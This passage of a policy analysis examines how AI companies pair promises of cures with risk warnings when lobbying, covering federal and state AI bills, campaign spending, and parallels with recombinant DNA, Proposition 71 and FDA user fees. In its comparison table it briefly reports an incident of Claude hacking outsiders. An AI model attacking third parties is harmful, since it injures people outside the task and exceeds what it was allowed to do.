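| A federal body that can test models | Anthropic, OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum | Granted, through CAISI | Many other commenters backed its parent agency, NIST |
| Preemption of state laws | Google, OpenAI | In part: agencies may weigh a state's AI rules when they award money | Congress had just debated a ban on state AI laws |
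| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Google, OpenAI | Missing from the plan, though Trump spoke in favor | Nearly all the individual commenters were worried about copyright |
| No sales of H20 chips to China | Anthropic | Refused; the plan backs export controls, but the administration had reversed its policy on the H20 | The White House had its own trade policy |

Industry groups were delighted with the plan, which Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) described as the technology industry's dream. Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, including those on power, federal adoption and testing at CAISI. It regretted that the plan did little to require transparency from developers, and it objected to the decision on the H20 chip.

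None of this proves that the letters caused the plan. Trump had ordered his officials to pursue "global AI dominance" two weeks before they asked for comments. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the administration had already committed itself to American leadership and to sparing companies burdensome rules, and that Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Because the administration and the companies already shared these aims, the plan could match the letters even if the letters persuaded no one.

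The new administration may also have influenced the companies, which knew what it liked and wrote accordingly. Tech Brew counted 22 uses of the word "freedom" in OpenAI's 15-page letter. A company that asks for what the government already intends to do will look influential afterwards, and it has an incentive to tell customers and investors that the government listened.

The evidence of influence would be better if the companies had obtained something the administration would otherwise have refused. The best candidate is the survival of federal model testing, since this White House disliked most things with "safety" in their name. But many organizations outside the industry had also supported NIST, and the companies had argued for testing by citing weapons and China. Their letters hardly mentioned cures, so that promise can't have contributed much to whatever the letters achieved.

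Mark Brakel, the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, described the companies' lobbying in *The White House AI Action Plan*, a short talk given before the plan came out. He said companies exaggerate the threat from China, undermine state laws and distract officials with minor matters such as tax credits for training data center ventilation engineers. He asked them to bring what they say in Washington closer to what they say on podcasts about massive risks. Brakel admits to a bias, and he is unfair to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* when he says it has an undertone of "if we do anything, then China will win", because the essay also makes safety a condition of success. But his main complaint fits the letters.

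### How large a risk feels

The psychological case for the pairing starts with an experiment about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, not AI. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people short texts that said only that the benefits were high or low, or only that the risks were high or low. People then rated both. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks as lower, although the text had not mentioned risk, and those who read that the risks were high tended to rate the benefits as lower.

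Finucane and colleagues attributed this to what they called the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit by their general feeling about whether a thing is good or bad. In a separate experiment, people under time pressure showed the pattern more strongly, presumably because they had less chance to think about risk and benefit separately. In the real world, risk and benefit often go together, since a powerful drug may have serious side effects and a harmless one may do nothing.

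If this carries over to AI, a promise to cure cancer should make the technology feel safer, even with no evidence about its safety. But a company that uses the pairing also warns that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, which should make the cure seem less likely. The experiment gives no clear prediction for a message that contains both. The effect would depend on which half the audience finds more vivid, and perhaps on which it hears last.

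Research on persuasion helps a little more. In a 1999 review of experiments, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe found that messages were more credible and more persuasive when they admitted a drawback and answered it than when they left it out. Outside advertising, messages that admitted a drawback without answering it were less persuasive than those that didn't mention it.

This gives companies a reason to include every part of the argument. A warning about weapons on its own would raise a drawback without answering it, and a safety pledge provides the answer. It would also explain why Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, which contained both, was well received. That explanation is plausible but speculative, because most such experiments test single messages on ordinary readers, whereas a senator's staff will soon hear from the other side.

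Surveys about AI itself have not yet settled the matter. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used answers from 1,099 Americans in 2023, reports that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. A safety pledge that raises trust in a company might therefore reduce support for regulating it. But the survey shows only a correlation, and people who already dislike regulation may trust companies for that reason.

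*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of survey answers to compare people who see AI mainly as an opportunity with people who see it mainly as a risk. Believing that AI will make life easier was the strongest influence on seeing it as an opportunity. Support for legal regulation depended largely on whether people thought the European Union's existing rules were adequate. Among those who saw AI as an opportunity, political ideology mattered less than the content of the policy. So the people most receptive to promises of benefit may still want regulation if they think current rules are too weak.

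A survey experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the question by asking respondents to choose between two imaginary rules for AI. Each rule aims either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, and is written by either public authorities or technology firms. Because the purpose and the writers vary separately, the design can distinguish dislike of a rule from distrust of the people who wrote it. But each rule has only one purpose, so the experiment can't show what happens when a company offers safety and innovation together.

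Opinion polls suggest that if the pairing reassures the public, the effect is small. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. They had no more confidence in the government to regulate it. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

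In the Pew survey, 44% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, while only about a quarter or fewer expected the same for schools, jobs or the economy. Companies that want to sound hopeful therefore have good reason to talk about health. The public seems to accept this promise more readily than the others, while still distrusting the companies that make it.

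The polls can't show what people would think of AI if companies had never mentioned cures, and opinion might have been worse. The warnings may also have been more persuasive than the promises, since most Americans now share the fear for human survival that Altman and Amodei have expressed. But people have other reasons to dislike AI, including electricity prices and lost jobs, and few voters read chief executives' essays.

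### What happened to the state bills

Bills offer the best chance to see whether the pairing influences officials' decisions, because a governor has to sign or veto them and usually explains why.

| Proposal | Company positions at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Google, Meta and OpenAI against; Elon Musk of xAI for; Anthropic found that the final version's benefits likely outweighed its costs | Vetoed, September 2024 |
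| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for; Anthropic against | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1, July 2025 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic for; OpenAI against; Meta called it a step in the right direction after it passed | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Trade groups for Amazon, Google and Meta against; Anthropic's policy chief critical | Signed in a weaker form, December 2025 |

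SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with such risks. The benefits it appealed to were growth and jobs rather than medical or scientific advances.

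Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument in his veto message. He began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of their use, and so might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He came closest to promising a benefit when he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", but he mentioned no disease.

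"Innovation" can mean a cure or just a profitable product. A governor who defends innovation doesn't have to say which he means, so nobody can later check whether it arrived. If the companies' promises did affect Newsom, they appear in his message only as this vaguer term.

Legislators who wanted regulation put the pairing in SB 1047. The bill opened with findings that AI could bring "advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science", then warned that it might help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, wrote SB 53 a year later, and its findings repeated the passage about medicine almost word for word and again warned of catastrophic risks.

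Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second, so the paired findings can't explain the different outcomes. The content had changed. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the heavier liability, and it requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It drew on a report by experts Newsom convened after the veto, and a leading AI company publicly supported it. Newsom said the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive.

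Governor Kathy Hochul's argument for New York's RAISE Act had even less to do with cures. She presented the law as building on California's SB 53 and filling a gap Washington had left. Before signing, she negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, praised both laws by name in June 2026. Companies seem to have come around because the laws mostly require them to publish what they already publish, which is a simpler explanation than a change in their views on risk.

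### Preemption and the change of mood in Washington

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had more lobbyists in Washington than their critics did, but in 2025 they lost the Senate vote on a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 to 1. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, worker and consumer advocates defeated the ban by arguing that it would strip states of tools they were already using. Senators could weigh that loss immediately, while the gain from faster AI was distant and nobody had shown that state laws were delaying that gain.

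Republicans in Congress tried again that winter, in the annual defense bill, and failed after a backlash that included Republican governors. Meanwhile, someone leaked a draft executive order in which Trump would attack the state laws directly. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, the draft said SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, and blamed the state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

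Risk warnings can backfire. In 2023, Senator Durbin found the companies' pleas for regulation remarkable. Two and a half years later, officials drafting an order for the president treated the same behavior as a trick. The audience had changed more than the warnings had. A message that depends on trust will do little to persuade officials who have already decided that the speaker is self-interested.

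Those officials changed their minds within months. Until April 2026, administration officials had mostly dismissed talk of national security risks from AI and had concentrated on preempting state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced that month that its Mythos model had unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. By June, Trump had signed his order on testing models for cyber capabilities.

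This is the strongest evidence that a company's message can influence officials, and it suggests that information is what influences them. Anthropic told the government about a specific danger in an existing model, and the government's own specialists could check it. They couldn't check a promised cure in the same way. Hope for medical or scientific benefits also had little to do with the shift in Washington.

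The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, came out days after Trump signed his order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the bill's main requirements for frontier developers: transparency, critical safety incident reports, whistleblower protection, and a role for independent organizations that verify safety. Combined with the three-year preemption of state laws, these requirements resemble the bargain Lehane proposed for OpenAI in 2025, except that the developers' duties would be written into law.

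Bullock calls the House draft bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption clause would override too many state laws. Roll Call notes that the draft deals mainly with model safety and effects on workers, so it was a response to fears more than to hopes. The draft also faced political obstacles. Trahan's part in it put her at odds with Democratic leaders, and the White House remained skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

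### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

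The rule on blocking models matters most, because it decides who wins when the evidence is unclear. Under Anthropic's draft, a government would presumably lose in court if its test results were as ambiguous as those Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause pledge, and the company could release the model. Without such a rule, officials could hold back a competitor's or critic's product on a vague suspicion, and the June 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic a reason to worry. But the rule is a much weaker protection than readers of Amodei's warnings would expect him to propose.

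In July 2025, Anthropic said that a single national standard would be ideal, but opposed preventing states from protecting their citizens "if the federal government fails to act". The clause replacing some state laws is consistent with that position if the federal law is strong enough, but critics complained that the law was too weak.

Leaked drafts are useful because companies write them for people who will read every clause. Anthropic publicly argues for regulation based on the scale of the danger, but its draft shows how much regulation it was willing to accept.

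Anthropic also seems to have influenced the Senate in a way that doesn't depend on persuasion. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. This account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, the senators wanted Anthropic's agreement before going ahead, perhaps because a bill opposed by the best-known safety company would be hard to defend as a safety bill. In that case, Anthropic's reputation for caution would give it something close to a veto.

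### Campaign money as a rival explanation

Legislators may also listen to AI companies because the companies and their investors spend money on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants lighter regulation, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favor safety rules. Meta set up its own groups with tens of millions of dollars to influence state politics.

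The planned spending against regulation was therefore more than six times Anthropic's gift. If Congress passes a weak law, money could explain it as well as arguments about cures could. Money could also explain part of the support for safety rules, since candidates who want them now have a wealthy backer too.

The dates rule out some versions of this explanation. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025, 11 months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a month after the Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. The largest companies got the veto they wanted before the super PACs existed, and lost or had to compromise afterwards.

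But politicians can respond to money before anyone spends it. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled that in 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who threatened America's technological future. The expert said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Ordinary lobbying began even earlier, and in 2023 industry hired 85% of the lobbyists in Washington who worked on AI.

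When a company uses both money and persuasion, their effects are hard to separate, and its election spending may not carry the same message as its policy advocacy. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group whose 2024 advertisements mostly didn't mention cryptocurrency and instead attacked or praised candidates on other subjects. If AI groups do the same, they could change who sits in Congress without voters hearing about AI's medical benefits or its dangers. To measure the pairing's effect, a researcher would then have to examine what legislators hear in private and compare those who took the money with those who didn't.

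## How biotechnology made the same case: recombinant DNA and stem cells

AI is too new for anyone to know how the promises and warnings about it will turn out. Biologists made a similar case in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. They warned of the dangers, restrained their own research and predicted new medicines, and enough time has passed to see how their warnings and predictions turned out.

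### A pause that scientists kept

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium E. coli. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters, and E. coli lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, called Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By mid-1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a convenient way to join genes and copy them in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do such work.

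*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts the dispute over recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, during most of the dispute. In June 1973, biologists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. They wrote that the experiments might relieve human health problems but that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

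The pledge came a year later in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause would hold back some worthwhile experiments. Boyer and Cohen, the two people best placed to use the method, were among the 11 who signed.

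The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments as the first voluntary one in the history of science and reports that scientists universally observed it. It lasted about seven months. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was similar, but it covered only Anthropic's own work, while Berg's group had asked everyone to stop together. Most of the scientists who could do the recombinant DNA experiments also relied on the same few public funders.

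### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to end the pause. Nearly all the people Berg invited were molecular biologists who wanted to get back to work. The organizers asked speakers to play down the benefits, and David Baltimore told the opening session that the hazards were the more important subject, but one working group still began its report with the benefits.

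Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, promoted the most useful idea: doing the experiments in bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The next morning they agreed to resume work under safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

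In the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), Berg and the other organizers made modest claims about medicine. They wrote that nobody had yet put the techniques to practical use, but that they expected significant uses to come.

An NIH committee adopted the scientists' statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended, and the NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each experiment a laboratory safety level based on its risk, from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. They also set safety levels for the bacteria, and at the middle level scientists had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules, but private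 companies that took no government money did not have to follow them.

### How caution became an argument against a law

The warnings alarmed people outside biology more than the scientists had expected. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had paid little attention printed scare headlines after Asilomar, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium that affected Harvard and lasted seven months.

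Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported in August 1977 that many scientists had urged Congress that spring to pass uniform national rules before other towns wrote their own. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support for the House bill when an amendment weakened the clause that would override local rules. The chairman of the House committee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

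The universities were asking for preemption to avoid a patchwork of local rules, the same reason OpenAI and Google gave in 2025. But the House bill would have replaced local rules with binding federal ones that also covered private companies, so the universities' position was closer to OpenAI's in June 2026 than to the company's March 2025 offer of voluntary testing.

Kennedy's Senate bill would have gone further by creating an 11-member commission to license and inspect laboratories, with six members who had never worked in biological research. In the summer of 1977, Sullivan noted in *Legislating the Laboratories* that the preambles of both bills mentioned the benefits of the research as well as its hazards. California's SB 1047 did the same in 2024.

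Biologists responded with a campaign that combined reassurances about safety with promises of benefit. In a few weeks, 277 participants in two scientific conferences signed protests. One group wrote that "no indication of actual danger has been uncovered" and that the rules could "deprive society of needed improvements in public health" and other fields. Maxine Singer, an organizer of Asilomar, vouched for the NIH guidelines in a letter and reminded her reader that she had been among the first to warn of the hazards, which made her reassurance more credible.

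Insulin was the campaign's best example. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 article in *Reason*, reported that scientists had just copied the rat insulin gene in bacteria, then described the inspectors and daily fines in Kennedy's bill. People already knew what insulin was and who needed it, so it was a much more specific promise than a cure for cancer.

The scientists also had evidence they had lacked in 1974. About 50 researchers met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that nobody could make K12, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, cause an epidemic by inserting DNA. They had heard of tests in which the bacteria failed to colonize human volunteers. Sullivan reported that some of the people who first raised the alarm now believed scientists could do the research in absolute safety, although they had an interest in believing it.

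The effect of the lobbying is harder to judge. It clearly mattered in New York, where Governor Hugh Carey vetoed a restrictive state bill in 1977 after biologists lobbied him furiously, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). In Washington the legislation died in a House committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other. Kennedy had put off action on his own bill that September. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Burke Zimmerman, a House aide, blamed the many amendments, inertia and scientists who misunderstood administrative law.

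The scientists may have helped mainly by delaying the bill. One university lobbyist told Fields that the bill's opponents hoped the Senate would not take it up "so it can fester awhile". Zimmerman's subcommittee tried again with a simpler bill that would have applied the NIH's safety rules to everyone for two years, but that failed too. Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, and the guidelines remained voluntary for companies.

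### Human insulin

In the summer of 1978, a team from Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded, and City of Hope, a California medical center, got bacteria to make human insulin. The drug company Eli Lilly turned this into a product called Humulin and applied for approval on 14 May 1982. The FDA granted it on 28 October. The agency's average review at the time took 30.5 months, according to a former FDA reviewer's account published by the Cato Institute.

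The promise came true eight years after Berg's letter. By that measure, AI companies have until 2031, eight years after Altman's 2023 testimony, to fulfill theirs.

But insulin was an unusually easy case. Doctors had treated diabetes with insulin from pigs and cattle since 1922, so Lilly only had to show that insulin made by bacteria worked as well and was safe. FDA historian Junod (2007) describes a trial in which doctors switched 121 of 243 patients to the new insulin, and three months later those patients needed the same daily dose as before. Phase 2 trials usually test whether a drug works at all, which is much harder to show, and AI-designed drugs have so far done no better than others in these trials.

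The gain for patients was real but modest at first. The new insulin, made in bacteria, ended fears that slaughterhouses would not supply enough, and it spared some people allergic reactions. It has since almost completely replaced animal insulin. It did not cure diabetes, and US list prices for insulin rose for decades, until Lilly cut the price of Humulin by 70% in 2023 after years of public anger.

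Growth hormone may have been the greater medical success. Until 1985, doctors treated children who lacked it with hormone taken from human corpses, and some of those children later died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The FDA had the product withdrawn in May 1985 and approved a recombinant DNA version, which could not carry the disease. Junod reports 33 cases of the disease in the United States and 74 in France, which kept using the old product longer.

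Promises of safety also shaped how Lilly made insulin. It used bacteria with such specialized dietary needs that they could not survive outside the laboratory. It also made the two chains of the insulin molecule in separate tanks, so that no escaped bacterium could produce working insulin in a person's gut. Lilly and Genentech voluntarily submitted their production plans to the NIH committee. Both had good commercial reasons to cooperate, since they needed the FDA's approval and an accident could have ruined a new industry.

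Critics of the guidelines had warned that restrictions would delay medicines. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set research back by two or three years at most. The effect on any particular medicine is harder to estimate. Harvard researchers complained that the Cambridge moratorium had kept them from making a discovery in 1977 that scientists in California made instead. The team that won the race to produce human insulin synthesized the insulin gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells, which avoided the NIH's strictest rules.

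### Did Asilomar succeed?

The feared harm never appeared. The NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local committees. Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, considers the episode a model for introducing a new technology. He thinks scientists earned public trust by raising safety questions before anyone had been harmed. Berg was less comfortable when asked in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out. He said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*.

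Two historians of the episode are much more critical. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the citizens' board that reviewed the research for Cambridge, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that Asilomar's organizers had reduced a wide question to a technical one. They focused on laboratory accidents, set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, and invited few people who would have insisted on discussing those subjects.

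In *Molecular Politics*, Wright compares British and American policy from 1972 to 1982 and attributes it to struggles among corporations, scientists and other interests. She calls the changes after 1978 a "dismantling" of the controls and links them as much to competition between companies and countries as to evidence of safety.

Some of the record supports Wright. The Falmouth workshop concluded that K12 could not start an epidemic, but that did not settle whether a laboratory worker might fall ill or whether other microbes were as safe. As the NIH prepared to loosen its rules, Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that it was doing so "without any scientific criteria whatsoever" and had no program to measure the risks. Commercial interest was also growing fast. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered microbes, and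 Congress let universities patent discoveries made with federal money.

The later safety record shows that relaxing the rules did no visible damage, but not that the people who relaxed them had good reasons at the time. Fredrickson, defending Asilomar, similarly thinks that anyone judging the conference should ignore that the hazards never appeared, because nobody there could have known they wouldn't. By that standard, Walters has the better argument about laboratory safety, because the rules were careful and the NIH changed them as scientists gained experience. But Krimsky and Wright are more convincing about who framed the question, since the scientists who wanted to do the research decided which risks counted. AI companies likewise decide which risks count when they write their own safety frameworks.

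### California's stem cell vote

California's Proposition 71 tested the promise of medical benefit largely apart from safety pledges. Stem cells can develop into other kinds of cell, and scientists hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on stem cells from human embryos. In November 2004 Californians voted 59% to 41% to let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research and create an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), to spend it.

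The campaign told voters that the research could lead to treatments for cancer, diabetes, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Its economists forecast that the state would get back at least $6.4 billion in taxes, royalties and health care savings. The measure also barred CIRM from funding the cloning of babies. This restricted the research in one respect, but the main objection was a moral one, to the destruction of embryos, rather than a fear of some future accident.

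By the time CIRM needed more money, in 2020, it had awarded about $2.7 billion, according to League of Women Voters of California's *Prop 14*. CBS News reported that more than a third of the original $3 billion had gone to building research facilities. The number of clinical trials CIRM had funded depended on who was counting:

- CalMatters (2020) reported 64.
- California Stem Cell Report (2020), a news site that follows the agency, reported 68.
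- The campaign for renewal claimed 90, according to CapRadio.

The campaign also credited CIRM with two FDA-approved drugs for deadly blood cancers. CIRM had paid for some of the early research behind them, and large drug companies brought them to market. The drugs help patients, but they are pills rather than the replacement cells that voters had heard about.

The treatment closest to the original idea was for severe combined immunodeficiency, or "bubble baby" disease, in which children are born without a working immune system. Doctors take the child's blood stem cells, correct the faulty gene and put the cells back. CalMatters reported that the FDA was reviewing the therapy but had not approved it. CIRM's most advanced trials were for relatively rare conditions, and critics pointed out that cancer and heart disease kill far more people.

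This record is disappointing only when compared with the campaign's promises. Sixteen years is not long to go from basic research to an approved treatment when trials alone take about ten, and the agency had to build laboratories first. Robert Klein, who led both campaigns and was CIRM's first chairman, also made the fair point that the federal government had still not funded any approved clinical trial of a treatment derived from human embryonic stem cells.

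The campaign repeated the promise in 2020, when it asked voters for another $5.5 billion through Proposition 14, including $1.5 billion for brain diseases such as Alzheimer's. Yes on 14 (2020) said the money would pursue "treatments and cures" for conditions including cancer, heart disease, diabetes, kidney disease, stroke, ALS and HIV/AIDS. The measure passed by 51.1% to 48.9%. Support had fallen by eight percentage points since 2004, though the pandemic and the much larger request may explain some of the drop.

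Supporters also cited a University of Southern California study, commissioned by CIRM, that estimated the sales and jobs the agency's spending had generated. Any $3 billion of public spending generates sales and jobs, so this was a much easier test than whether the state would get its money back, as forecast in 2004.

Progress since the vote has been mixed. In 2021 Orchard Therapeutics stopped investing in its bubble baby therapy to concentrate on other products, although the therapy had worked in nearly all of the children treated. A treatment can succeed in trials and still not reach patients if the disease is too rare to make it profitable. At its 20th anniversary, CIRM said its early research had progressed into "potential therapies" (CIRM).

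Still, when the money ran out, supporters had to return to California voters with a list of results, which opponents could compare with the promises. AI companies' audiences have not had such an accounting, and a permit, subsidy or preemption law with no end date would never force the companies to give one.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

| | Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Proposition 71, from 2004 | AI companies, from 2023 |
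|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the safety pledge | Scientists who wanted to do the experiments | Nobody made a comparable one | Companies that sell the systems |
| Who could check or enforce it | The NIH, through grants; university and city committees | Voters, over the spending, in 2020 | Mostly outsiders reading what companies publish; some government testers |
| How long the benefit took | Eight years to an approved drug | Two cancer pills within 16 years | No approved AI-discovered drug after three years; major proofs in mathematics |
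| Whether the feared harm appeared | No | Does not apply | No catastrophe; smaller incidents, such as Claude hacking outsiders |

Enforcement is the biggest difference between the biologists and the AI companies. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested recombinant DNA without permission on two patients in Israel and Italy who had an inherited blood disease. The NIH investigated, penalized him on his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years, which showed other grant holders the consequences of breaking the rules.

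That worked because most of the money for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was public. Biology later came to depend less on public money. By 1995 American industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on medical research, against $13.4 billion from the federal government. AI companies have always developed frontier models mainly with private money, so no funder has the NIH's power over them. The government can still put pressure on them through its contracts, but the Department of War did so to punish Anthropic for keeping a limit on military uses.

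Biologists relaxed their rules while tests were making the danger look smaller, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while its own tests were making the danger harder to rule out.

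## What drug companies promised in return for faster approval and free pricing

Eli Lilly brought its bacterial insulin to market in 1982 under the ordinary rules. In the following decades, drug companies asked the government for different rules and promised patients more medicines sooner in return. They are a useful comparison for AI companies, which also make specific requests and point to future benefits. Two of the drug companies' bargains date from 1992 and changed how the FDA approves drugs. Another, over prices, lasted until 2022, and companies and Congress are still fighting about it.

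| Bargain | Benefit promised | What companies undertook | What they received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User fees, 1992 | New drugs sooner | To pay for more FDA reviewers | Deadlines for the FDA's reviews | Approvals about 10 months faster by 2002; a dispute over safety |
| Accelerated approval, 1992 | Drugs for serious diseases years sooner | To prove the benefit in a later trial | Approval on early evidence | Access about three years earlier; more than half of the later trials late |
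| Free pricing, until 2022 | Future medicines | Nothing specific | No price negotiation by Medicare | Hard to measure, since nobody can see a drug that a price limit prevented |

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the years before 1992, the FDA took about 30 months on average to review a drug, according to Regulation's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA* (2002). Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies began paying for the reviews. They paid a one-time fee for each application to sell a drug, $100,000 at first and $573,500 by 2004, plus yearly fees for their factories and products. The FDA could collect the money only if it kept spending as much of its own budget on drug reviews as before, so Congress couldn't use the fees to replace tax funding.

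In return, the FDA agreed to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, a limit that Congress and the agency later shortened to 10. The limit was six months for priority drugs, those that offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. Acting meant giving the company a complete answer, which could be a refusal with a list of problems to fix.

The FDA used the fees to add about 1,000 people to its review staff, an increase of 77%. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For standard drugs with entirely new ingredients, however, the median rose again from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months.

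Approvals had already been getting faster before the law, so some of this gain would have come anyway. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004) used data on 662 approvals to estimate that approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months to 20.4 by 2002 without the law. The actual figure was 14.2, so the law accounts for about six of the ten months saved, most of them in its first five years.

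The companies had promised patients faster drugs, but the law's deadlines applied to the FDA's responses to applications. The agency met its targets, but it approved only 14% of standard drugs within 12 months during the law's first five years, because many of its first responses were refusals. GAO's *FDA User Fees* (1994) had warned that the reports Congress required would not be enough to judge the law's effect on public health.

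The bargain also drew money away from the FDA's other work, such as regulating food and medical devices, because the agency had to keep up its own spending on drug reviews while Congress left pay raises unfunded. A study in *Health Affairs* found that approval speed depends on how much money the FDA has, not where it comes from, according to HBW Insight's *Rx Withdrawals*. If so, Congress could have achieved the same speed with tax money, without making the FDA depend on the companies it regulates.

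### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

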